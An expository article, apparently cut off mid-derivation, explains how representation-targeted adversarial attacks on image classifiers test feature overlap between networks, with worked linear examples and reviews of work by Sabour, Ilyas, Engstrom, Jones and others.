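# Representation-targeted adversarial attacks as a test of feature overlap between neural networks

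## What is being compared: features, representations and adversarial images

A representation-targeted adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a neural network's internal response to it matches the network's response to another chosen input. Researchers have applied these attacks mainly to image classifiers, which assign a photo to one of a fixed list of classes. One use is to find out how much two classifiers have in common.

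Suppose a program alters a photo of a dog in small steps until network A's internal response to it is close to A's response to a photo of a ship. To a person, the altered photo still looks like the dog. The experimenter then gives it to network B, which was not used to alter it, and compares B's internal response with B's response to the ship photo. If the two are close, the change affected both networks in a similar way, which is some evidence that they respond to the same patterns in images. If B responds much as it would to the original dog photo, the change worked only on A.

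In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran this comparison on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They call A the source network and B the destination network. An altered image transfers when it has its intended effect on both networks.

### Layers, representations and features

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. The final layer is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class, and the network outputs the class with the largest sum. The layer just before it is the representation layer, and the vector of its activations, r(x), is the network's representation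 of the image x. In ResNet-50, a widely used design and the source network in the ImageNet experiments, this vector has 2,048 entries.

A feature is a function from the input to a number, f: ℝⁿ → ℝ. Every unit in the network computes one, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), reserve the word for units of the representation layer, and the experiments on transfer mostly follow them. The word's meaning has since changed, partly because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that predicts and causally affects the expression of some concept. A finding about features in the older sense is therefore about activations, and does not establish whether two networks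 encode the same concepts.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input x + δ in which the change δ is small and the network's output is nevertheless wrong. "Small" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. There are two common ways to measure the change:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ. Springer and Mitchell's ImageNet attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm to 16/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so every value can change by up to 16 steps.

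The same change can look large in one norm and small in the other. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, holds 150,528 values. If an attack moves all of them by the full 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 24. A change with an ℓ2 length of 1, spread evenly over the same image, moves each value by about two thirds of 1/255. If the change were confined to a single value, it could take that value from zero to full intensity.

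Attacks also differ in their aim. A class-targeted attack looks for a δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label, "ship" for the dog photo. A representation-targeted attack looks for a δ that brings r(x + δ) close to the representation of one particular ship photo. The second is a far stricter demand, as the arithmetic of the final layer makes plain. Let w be the weights for a class and b its constant term. For "ship" to beat "dog", the altered image has to satisfy one inequality:

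(w_ship − w_dog) · r(x + δ) + (b_ship − b_dog) > 0

The target class's score must also exceed every other class's score, but each comparison is a single inequality on a weighted sum of activations. Changing a few units with large weights can be enough to satisfy these inequalities, even if the rest of the representation stays the same. A full match in ResNet-50 requires all 2,048 activations to come close to their target values. The predicted label then matches too, because the representation is the final layer's only input.

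Because of this difference, researchers can learn little about the inside of a network from label transfer alone. Springer and colleagues point out that a wrong label might carry over because the two networks share many features, or because they share a few especially vulnerable ones. Attacking the whole representation helps to separate the two cases. Springer and colleagues use the term "representation transferability" for the degree to which the match carries over to the second network.

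### Robust features, non-robust features and adversarial training

A small change to a photo of a dog can make a network classify it as a ship, even though a person still sees a dog. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation that shaped the later work. They suggested that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. In their account, networks learn these patterns along with sturdier ones because ordinary training rewards anything that helps predict the label.

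Their definitions use a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make to each input:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose a feature's correlation with the label is 0.5. If the attacker can shift the feature's value by at most 0.2 on any image, the correlation stays at or above 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 2, the correlation can fall to −1.5, and a feature that helped on clean images then indicates the wrong class.

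To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image with a small targeted attack so that a standard classifier assigned it to some other class t, and then relabelled the image as t. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy when t was chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, t depended on the true class. All altered dogs might be labelled "cat", for example, so a network that learned the robust dog patterns in them would tend to mistake ordinary dogs for cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which shows that the small alterations contain something that predicts the class of unaltered photos.

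This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses such a feature in one also reverses it in the other. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the relabelled images, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images, though this is a correlation in a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can arise in other ways, and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of some that do not exploit useful features.

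Non-robust features can also make sense to human viewers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues argue that many of them respond to small pieces of larger, recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to separate quirks of the dataset.

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network depend less on fragile patterns. Normal training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

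min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step the program searches for the δ that raises the loss most, then updates θ as usual with x + δ in place of x. The worst δ changes whenever θ does, so it is not obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the update with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory which implies that, for smooth networks, the gradient of the loss at the worst δ is a gradient of the worst-case loss.

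The robustness parameter ε is the size of the changes a network was trained to withstand, and ε = 0 means ordinary training. Papers often use the same letter for an attack's budget. In the ImageNet experiments, ε is an ℓ2 length and the budget is an ℓ∞ limit, so a "slightly robust" network, with ε between roughly 0.03 and 1, was trained only against changes far smaller than those in the attacks later made with it. Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison by Springer and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scored 94.1% and one trained with ε = 0.5 scored 86.5%.

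### Feature overlap and two scores

The dog-and-ship test is meant to reveal feature overlap. Springer and colleagues say that the features of two networks overlap when the input patterns that affect the features of one also affect those of the other. They use "pattern" to mean a set of inputs, so the pattern of stop signs is the set of all images with a stop sign in them. Under this definition, a unit in one network need not correspond to any single unit in the other. Overlap can also be asymmetric, with everything that affects network A's features also affecting network B's, while B's features respond to many other patterns as well. The definition doesn't include a numerical measure of overlap, so experimenters have to choose one.

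For a single altered image the common choice is cosine similarity. Let u be the destination network's representation of the altered dog and v its representation of the ship:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, so a faint response and a strong one in the same proportions count as identical. A positive score also doesn't show that two vectors are related. In ResNet-50 and many similar networks, the activations in the representation layer are never negative, and non-negative vectors tend to have a positive cosine even when they are unrelated. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 score about 0.75. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with non-negative data in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, and corrected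 for it by measuring the agreement that remained after shuffling the images.

The other score, linear centered kernel alignment or CKA, compares two whole networks over many images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Put the first network's representations of N images into a table R, one row per image and one column per unit, and the second network's into R′. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

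CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / (‖RᵀR‖_F ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared match between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that this sum also measures how well the two networks agree about which images resemble which, and so the score makes sense even for networks with different numbers of units. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, reordering its units or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

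CKA also gives unrelated representations a positive score, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. This score grows with the number of units relative to the number of images, and is about 0.67 for pure noise with 2,048 units and 1,000 images. CKA can also drop for trivial reasons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a case in which moving one image's representation far enough reduced the CKA of two otherwise identical tables almost to zero.

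### The universality hypothesis

Interest in feature overlap comes largely from the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as the claim that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers who take individual networks apart to study them could catalogue visual features once, in something like a periodic table, and find the same features in other networks. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to hope for universality: behaviour common to many networks should depend on what those networks share, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

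Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve-detecting units in four network designs, among other low-level examples. There is more evidence now, but it is still mixed. Mahner and colleagues reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions of object similarity and scored how reliably each dimension reappeared in the other models. After correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, and most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, that the representations themselves converge, and finds the strong form less well supported. Much of the support for the strong form comes from similarity scores such as CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that the convergence measured by global scores like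 these largely disappears after correction for chance, though networks still agree on which images are near neighbours.

Ordinary photos create a further difficulty that better baselines would not remove. As Olah and colleagues point out, a detector for fur and a detector for the body of a dog will be active on nearly the same pictures, even though they are different features. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, make the point about similarity scores in general: two networks can use different parts of the input and still produce similar representations, and the score will not reveal the difference. An image altered to suit one network can separate features that occur together in ordinary photos, because the alteration needs to contain only what that network responds to. If network A responds to fur and network B to the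 outline of the body, an image with the fur added and the outline missing will match a dog in A but not in B.

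## Steering one image's internal representation toward another's

Before neural networks took over image recognition, many programs described a photo with SIFT, a hand-designed summary of the brightness gradients in each part of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recount in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* that Tatu and colleagues found that a little structured noise could make the SIFT descriptions of any two images nearly identical. Szegedy and colleagues found that an imperceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first posted in November 2015, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) extended the attack from a network's predicted class to its internal representation.

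### The first attack

Sabour and colleagues begin with two photos: a starting image x₀, which they alter, and a target image x_t, which they call the guide. Let φₖ(x) be the activations of layer k for image x. The attack solves

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x_t)‖₂² over x, subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ < B

where B is the budget, usually 10 of the 255 steps of a colour value. No class label appears in the problem. Their optimiser, L-BFGS-B, estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients and keeps each pixel value within a fixed interval.

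Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Sabour and colleagues attacked its third convolutional layer, its fifth pooling layer and its 4,096-unit representation layer, FC7. In a test at FC7 with 100 random pairs of photos and a perturbation limit of 10, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the starting image's label, and it gave the target's label in 95% of cases.

To measure how close the match was, they divided the distance from the altered image to the target by the distance from the starting image to the target. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. The average ratios for CaffeNet were:

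| Layer and weights | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Second convolutional layer, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A representation can be close to the target's and still be unlike that of any real photo, so Sabour and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7, and in 95% they shared at least two. A Gaussian fitted to the target's neighbours also described the altered images well. It did not describe images from a class-targeted attack well, even when centred on each image's own nearest neighbour.

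Representation-targeted attacks also changed the network's response more than class-targeted attacks did. Sabour and colleagues found that, of the FC7 units active for the starting image, the altered image or both, 39% were active for both after a class-targeted attack, compared with 12% after a representation-targeted attack. This fits how the final layer computes labels, since producing a wrong label requires much less change than matching another image's full representation.

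The attack came as close to the target in an untrained network with random orthonormal weights as it did in the trained network. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the effect may come from the architecture. A close match in the source network is therefore no evidence about what that network has learned.

The attack sometimes failed. On some low-resolution images and handwritten digits, it needed a perturbation so large that traces of the target became visible. CaffeNet also became hard to attack at FC7 after further training on a dataset of photographic styles.

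In the paper's one brief transfer test, Sabour and colleagues used the same 100 pairs and showed images made with one network to the others, which misclassified 54% of them on average. The wrong label was usually not the target's. Networks of that period also mislabelled many unaltered photos, so some of these errors would have occurred without an attack. The test compared labels and didn't directly measure whether the representations transferred, but it does suggest that a nearly complete match in one ordinary network carries over poorly to another. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first targeted attack that used a target image's features specifically to fool other networks came in 2019.

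### The general algorithm

Later programs mostly replace L-BFGS-B with a simpler loop. The version in CleverHans, a software library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, has four settings: the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the layer. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) write out a similar loop in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* With r(x) for the activations of the chosen layer, it runs as follows:

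1. Choose a target image x_t and a layer, and record r(x_t).
2. Choose a starting image x₀ of another class, a measure of distance and a budget B. Set x = x₀.
3. Run x through the network and compute the loss, for example L(x) = ½‖r(x) − r(x_t)‖₂².
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, leaving the network's weights fixed.
5. Move x a small step against the gradient: x ← x − η∇L(x), where η is the step size.
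6. Clip x: return any pixel value that has moved more than B from its starting value to the nearest allowed value.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the distance is small enough or the steps run out.

The gradient in step 4 has a simple form:

∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ (r(x) − r(x_t))

The Jacobian J(x) lists how much each activation changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Suppose that raising one pixel value by one step raises unit 1 by 0.5 and unit 2 by 0.2, and that unit 1 is 3 below its target while unit 2 is 1 above. The gradient for that pixel is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.3. Because the gradient is negative, the program raises the pixel value, which moves unit 1 toward its target more than it moves unit 2 away from its target. If the pixel value started at 120 and the budget is 10, clipping stops it at 130.

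The shape of the Jacobian helps to explain why such matches exist. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied a large network that turns 150,528 input values into a representation of only 1,024 numbers. For very small changes to an image, at least 149,504 independent directions leave the representation unchanged. A few of the remaining directions have a very large effect. The representation changed about a hundred times as fast along the directions the attack followed as along random ones, so a small change in the right direction can move it a long way, while random noise of the same size barely affects it.

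Computing the Jacobian once is not always enough. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation at the starting image, the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the target. The loop avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient after every step.

### What each choice changes

The choice of layer determines how much of the network's processing the attack redirects. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations at several depths and found that the altered image's activations usually began to resemble the target's at the attacked layer, while earlier layers still resembled the starting image. An attack on the representation layer can thus closely match the target there while much of the earlier processing still reflects the dog. Matching an early layer is harder, as the table shows for the second convolutional layer.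 Depth also affects how well the attack transfers to other networks. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which describes a related attack on intermediate layers, reports that the best layers for transfer separated the classes well but were not too closely tied to the source network's output.

A larger perturbation budget allows a closer match but makes the change to the image easier to see. The choice of distance affects what counts as success more than whether the attack works. A cosine match requires only the right proportions among the activations, while a Euclidean match also requires the right overall magnitude.

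In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) introduced LOTS, an iterative variant whose target can be any vector, not just the representation of a single image. They used it on face recognition systems, with the average representation of several photos of a person as the target. Using photos of twelve other people, they could imitate every one of about 2,600 identities in systems that compare representations by distance. LOTS sets no fixed limit on how much the image can change and stops when the match is close enough. Rozsa and colleagues capped it at 500 steps to limit computation, and noted that longer runs tended to leave highly visible marks.

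The starting image affects how far the representation has to move. Photos of two similar dog breeds may already have similar representations, so a match between them would show little. This is one reason to start from an image of another class.

The step size mainly affects running time. Salman and colleagues needed about 25,000 steps at a size of 0.001 and about 3,000 at 0.09, and the altered images looked the same. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a common update for class-targeted attacks that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. The ImageNet attacks by Springer and colleagues add momentum, blurred gradients and random image transformations to this update.

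### Inverted images

Without a tight limit on how much the image can change, the same loop can reconstruct an image from its representation. The program can start from an unrelated photo or random noise and alter it until its representation matches the target's, which produces what is called an inverted image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used this method to find out what information a representation keeps. They started from noise and minimised

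‖r(x) − r(x_t)‖₂² / ‖r(x_t)‖₂² + λR(x)

The second term, R(x), penalises images that look unnatural. It discourages extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Different runs gave visibly different reconstructions of the same photo, although the network's representations of them were practically equivalent. The penalty makes the images easier to recognise, but some of what a viewer recognises may come from the penalty instead of the network, which makes the images harder to interpret.

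Bounded and inverted images suit different comparisons between networks. A bounded attack keeps the image close to a real photo, so any movement of a destination network's response toward the target must come from a small change to the image. An inverted image may be unlike any photo, and can be used to test whether the destination network also treats two very different inputs as equivalent. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) bases a similarity measure on this second comparison, starting each inversion from random pixel values.

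### Matches in ordinary and robust networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) suggested in a later paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, that making representations sufficiently regular might prevent images that look nothing alike from having matching representations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found strong support for a version of this idea in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers with ones adversarially trained with a robustness parameter of ε = 3. Most of the experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

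Engstrom and colleagues took two random test images and altered one until its representation matched the other's. They allowed changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 1,000, which was effectively no limit, because two 224 by 224 colour images with values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 388 apart. In the ordinary network, the altered image still tended to look like the starting image, although its representation was nearly the same as the target's. In the robust network, the altered image came to look like the target, with its main features recognisable but not exactly reproduced. The robust network gave the same result when they started from noise, and even when the target belonged to a class that was absent from the training data. They used no penalty on unnatural images, so the visible features could not have come from one.

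One possible explanation is that robust training simply makes a network insensitive to small changes, which forces the attack to make larger ones. Engstrom and colleagues examined this by repeating the matching with a range of ℓ2 limits. In ordinary networks they could get close to the target's representation without moving far from the starting image, but in the robust network this required a limit much larger than the ε = 3 used in training. With tight limits the match was poor, but some features of the target were already visible. They took this as a sign that two images may have to look alike to have similar representations in robust networks. Their evidence for the visual resemblance is weaker than their distance measurements because it consists of example images.

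Newer designs have the same weakness as the ordinary ResNet-50. Shams and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to grade eye disease from photos of the retina, and then attacked it. The altered photos looked almost unchanged, but their representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with those of the target images and 0.34 with those of the originals. The network's accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 6%.

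A match inside one network therefore does not show that the target's content is present in the image. Suppose the program has matched a dog photo to a ship photo in an ordinary ResNet-50, and the altered photo shows no visible ship. The altered photo may contain small patterns that also occur in real photos of ships, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, or it may contain noise that this particular network happens to respond to strongly. The distance to the target is small either way, so we cannot tell which from the source network alone. A destination network can help, because it is less likely to respond the same way to noise fitted to another network's weights. With a robust source network, parts of a ship may be visible in the altered image, and a destination network might respond to them as it would to any picture of a ship.

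## When a transferred match implies shared features: small mathematical cases

In linear networks, we can check directly whether a transferred match reflects features that both networks share. Experimenters cannot do this with real classifiers because nobody has a full list of their features. A linear network's representation is a matrix times the input, r_A(x) = Ax, and each row of A lists the weights of one unit. We can find the outcome of an attack with a short calculation and compare it with the known features.

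### The smallest match

Let d = x_t − x₀ be the difference between the target and the starting image. A change δ produces an exact match in network A if A(x₀ + δ) = Ax_t, which simplifies to

Aδ = Ad

One solution is δ = d, which replaces the starting image with the target. Every other network would then respond as it does to the target, whatever its features, so this match would not be evidence of shared features. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, similarly notes that in real networks many images match a given representation, so it is critical to search locally from the starting image.

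To find the smallest solution, split d into two perpendicular parts. The first is P_A d, the projection of d onto A's row space, which is the set of all weighted sums of A's rows. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, P_A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. The second part, d − P_A d, is perpendicular to every row, so A does not respond to it at all. Every solution consists of P_A d plus some change that A ignores, and any such addition makes δ longer. The smallest exact match in the ℓ2 norm is therefore

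δ* = P_A d

Plain gradient descent without a budget converges to the same δ*. For a linear network the gradient is Aᵀ(Ax − Ax_t), a weighted sum of A's rows, so every update stays in the row space. Updates that keep only the sign of each gradient entry can leave the row space, adding changes that A maps to zero.

Suppose a second linear network, B, receives the altered image. A full match in B requires the change Bd, but the attack produces BP_A d, leaving a gap of B(d − P_A d). This gap is zero for every d exactly when B maps to zero every change that A maps to zero. Equivalently, B's row space lies inside A's, so each of B's units is a weighted sum of A's units.

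A similar result holds for nonlinear networks. If B's representation is some function of A's, r_B(x) = g(r_A(x)), then two images with the same representation in A also have the same representation in B. Conversely, if every pair of images that matches in A also matches in B, such a function g exists. Experiments can't fully check this condition because they test only the pairs that the search finds, and those pairs match only approximately. If g is steep, a small difference between two representations in A can become a large one in B.

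### Overlap has a direction

Suppose images have three values and d = (2, 2, 2). Network A has two units, which copy coordinates 1 and 2. Network B has two units, which copy coordinates 2 and 3, and network C has one unit, which copies coordinate 2. The smallest perturbation that matches the target in A is (2, 2, 0). Matching the target in B requires a change of (2, 2) in its units, but this perturbation produces (2, 0), so the squared distance to the target falls from 8 to 4. The same perturbation changes C's unit by the required 2, so C matches the target exactly.

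The table lists the share of each network's squared gap that each attack closes:

| Source network | Change to the image | Closed in A | Closed in B | Closed in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reads 1 and 2) | (2, 2, 0) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| B (reads 2 and 3) | (0, 2, 2) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| C (reads 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The match transfers completely from A to C, but only halfway from C to A. Testing only A's attack on C would show that A's features include C's, but an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the two networks have the same features. Showing that they do requires tests in both directions. In the extreme case, the source network reads every coordinate, so its smallest match is the target image itself, which transfers to every network, however few features that network has.

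Nanda and colleagues' measure of shared invariance has this asymmetry built in. It takes one network as the reference, and the score generally changes when the two networks swap roles. The measure is closely related to the linear case, where the altered image and the target differ by d − P_A d. This difference doesn't change A's representation, so the transfer test also checks whether it changes B's.

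The choice of images matters too. If d = (2, 2, 0), A's attack closes B's gap completely even though B also reads coordinate 3, because the two images do not differ there. If d = (2, 0, 2), the same attack closes none of it. Averaged over differences that point equally often in every direction, the share of B's squared gap that A's attack closes is

‖BP_A‖²_F / ‖B‖²_F

This is 1/2 for A and B above. For two linear networks with random weights, 2,048 units and 150,528 input values, the average is 2,048/150,528, or about 1.4%, which gives an idea of how much transfer to expect by chance. Unrelated networks would probably score higher on real photos, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, which would concentrate the image differences and the trained weights in far fewer directions.

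### What a budget changes

Without a budget, the size of the weights makes no difference to the attack. Multiplying one of A's rows by ten doesn't change A's row space, so the smallest match stays the same. When the budget is too small for a full match, the change that reduces the loss most depends heavily on the weights.

Suppose an image has two values and d = (2, 2). Network A has one unit that multiplies coordinate 1 by a weight w and another that copies coordinate 2. The attack minimises

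w²(2 − δ₁)² + (2 − δ₂)²

while keeping the ℓ2 length of δ within the budget. If the budget is too small for an exact match, the solution is δ₁ = 2w²/(w² + λ) and δ₂ = 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the positive number that makes the length of δ equal to the budget. Network C again reads only coordinate 2.

| Weight w | Budget | Best change | Squared gap closed in A | Squared gap closed in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
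| 10 | 1 | (1.00, 0.02) | 74% | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | (1.94, 0.49) | 99% | 43% |
| 10 | 2.83 | (2.00, 2.00) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | (0.36, 0.93) | 64% | 72% |

In the first row, C's representation barely changes, even though A depends on everything that C depends on, because nearly the whole budget goes to coordinate 1, where a small change has a large effect on A. Failed transfer under a budget therefore doesn't prove that two networks lack shared features. A close match in the source network doesn't guarantee transfer either. At a budget of 2, A's match is 99% complete, while C's is less than half complete.

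Reducing the weight on coordinate 1 to 0.5 makes the match in A slightly worse and the match in C far better. Mild adversarial training may similarly reduce the weight on a real network's most easily changed features, which would help explain why Springer and colleagues found the best transfer from slightly robust source networks.

The ImageNet attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. Under this limit, the program in the example above could change both coordinates by the full amount, regardless of the weights. The weights do matter when several units combine the same pixels in different ways. Suppose A's units compute 10(x₁ + x₂) and x₁ − x₂, d = (4, 0), and each value can change by at most 1. The best change is then (1, 1), which leaves x₁ − x₂ the same, so the output of a network that computes only this difference doesn't change. If the weight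 of 10 drops to 0.5, the best change becomes (1, −1), which closes 75% of that network's squared gap.

### Linear networks that learned their weights

The weights in the examples so far were chosen by hand. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran class-targeted attacks on small linear networks with learned weights. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into a shorter list, h = W_e x, and then computes the class scores, W_d h. Because h has fewer entries than there are classes, the directions that represent the classes cannot all be perpendicular. Evidence for one class therefore also changes the scores of others, which Stevinson and colleagues call interference. Representing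 more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

The best attack can again be calculated. To raise the score of class k relative to class j as much as possible within an ℓ2 budget, the change has to satisfy

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where w_k and w_j are the rows of W_d for the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes that an ordinary gradient attack found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for networks with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about zero.

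A case with four classes in two dimensions shows how the arrangement of classes affects transfer. Suppose the first network represents classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the directions right, up, left and down. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 lowers the score of class 1 and raises that of class 2. It also raises the score of class 3 and lowers that of class 4 by the same amount, though it targets neither. Suppose a second network swaps the directions for classes 2 and 3. The attack still raises class 2 relative to class 1, by about 71% as much as the best attack of the same length on that network would. But it raises class 3 just as much as class 2, so the second network may well output class 3 instead.

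Stevinson and colleagues found that the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike. This is good evidence that transfer depends on shared internal structure, at least in networks this simple. However, the shared structure need not be meaningful. In the four-class example, more evidence for class 3 helps produce the label "2" only because of how the network has packed its classes together. Two networks that pack them the same way would both respond to that change, so their features overlap under the definition of Springer and colleagues. But this overlap comes partly from interference rather than from a common way of recognising class 2.

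### Features that occur together

Jones gives an example much like the fur and dog detectors. One network has a unit that responds only to cat ears, and the other has one that responds only to cat tails.

Suppose one unit outputs 1 when a photo shows a cat's ears and 0 otherwise, and another unit does the same for the tail. If 45 of 100 photos show both, 45 show neither, five show only the ears and five show only the tail, the correlation between the units is 0.8. The linear CKA of two single units is their squared correlation, here 0.64, even though no part of the cat affects both units.

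In the linear case, the numerator of CKA is proportional to ‖BΣAᵀ‖²_F, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which measures how strongly each pair of input values varies together across the photos. With ears as coordinate 1 and tail as coordinate 2, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The numerator is positive only because ears and tail have a covariance of 0.2 in the photos. The transfer formula, ‖BP_A‖²_F / ‖B‖²_F, does not contain Σ and gives zero.

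Collecting more photos of the same kind would not help, because ears and tails would still occur together. Nanda and colleagues write that similarity scores measure correlations and that invariances require interventions. Jones intervenes by starting with a photo of a toucan and altering it until the tail network's representation matches its representation of a cat. The altered image shows a toucan with a cat's tail, and only the tail unit responds to it. The starting photo has to come from another class, because a photo of a different cat would probably have ears already, and both units would respond to the altered image. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022), the research paper that Jones's article explains, used this method to show that networks of different designs are less similar than scores on ordinary photos suggest.

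Jones's example assumes that the tail unit responds only to tails. Real units are less selective, which can create the opposite problem. Let coordinate 1 be the strength of a tail and coordinate 2 the strength of a faint pixel pattern that never occurs in photos. Network A's unit computes x₁ + 10x₂, and network B's unit computes x₁. The second coordinate is zero in every photo, so the two units respond identically to all photos and any similarity score computed on them would be perfect. But if the target has a tail of strength 2 and the starting photo has none, then d = (2, 0) and the smallest change that produces a match in A is about (0.02, 0.20). This change is about a tenth as long as d, and it brings A's unit to its target of 2 almost entirely through the faint pattern. It moves B's unit only 1% of the way.

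The failed transfer correctly shows that the networks differ, since A responds to a pattern that B ignores. But both respond to tails, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have nothing in common. An experimenter who sees only the failure cannot distinguish this case from the ear and tail detectors, which share nothing.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a network's input can transfer, while attacks on its representations do not unless the networks' representations are geometrically aligned. The attacks on representations they describe are representation-space attacks, which add a change directly to the hidden activations. A representation-targeted attack changes only the image and uses a representation as its target, so their result does not rule out transfer tests.

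Their proof concerns two networks that compute exactly the same output in different internal coordinates. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of output weights. The second has

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w̃ = Qᵀw

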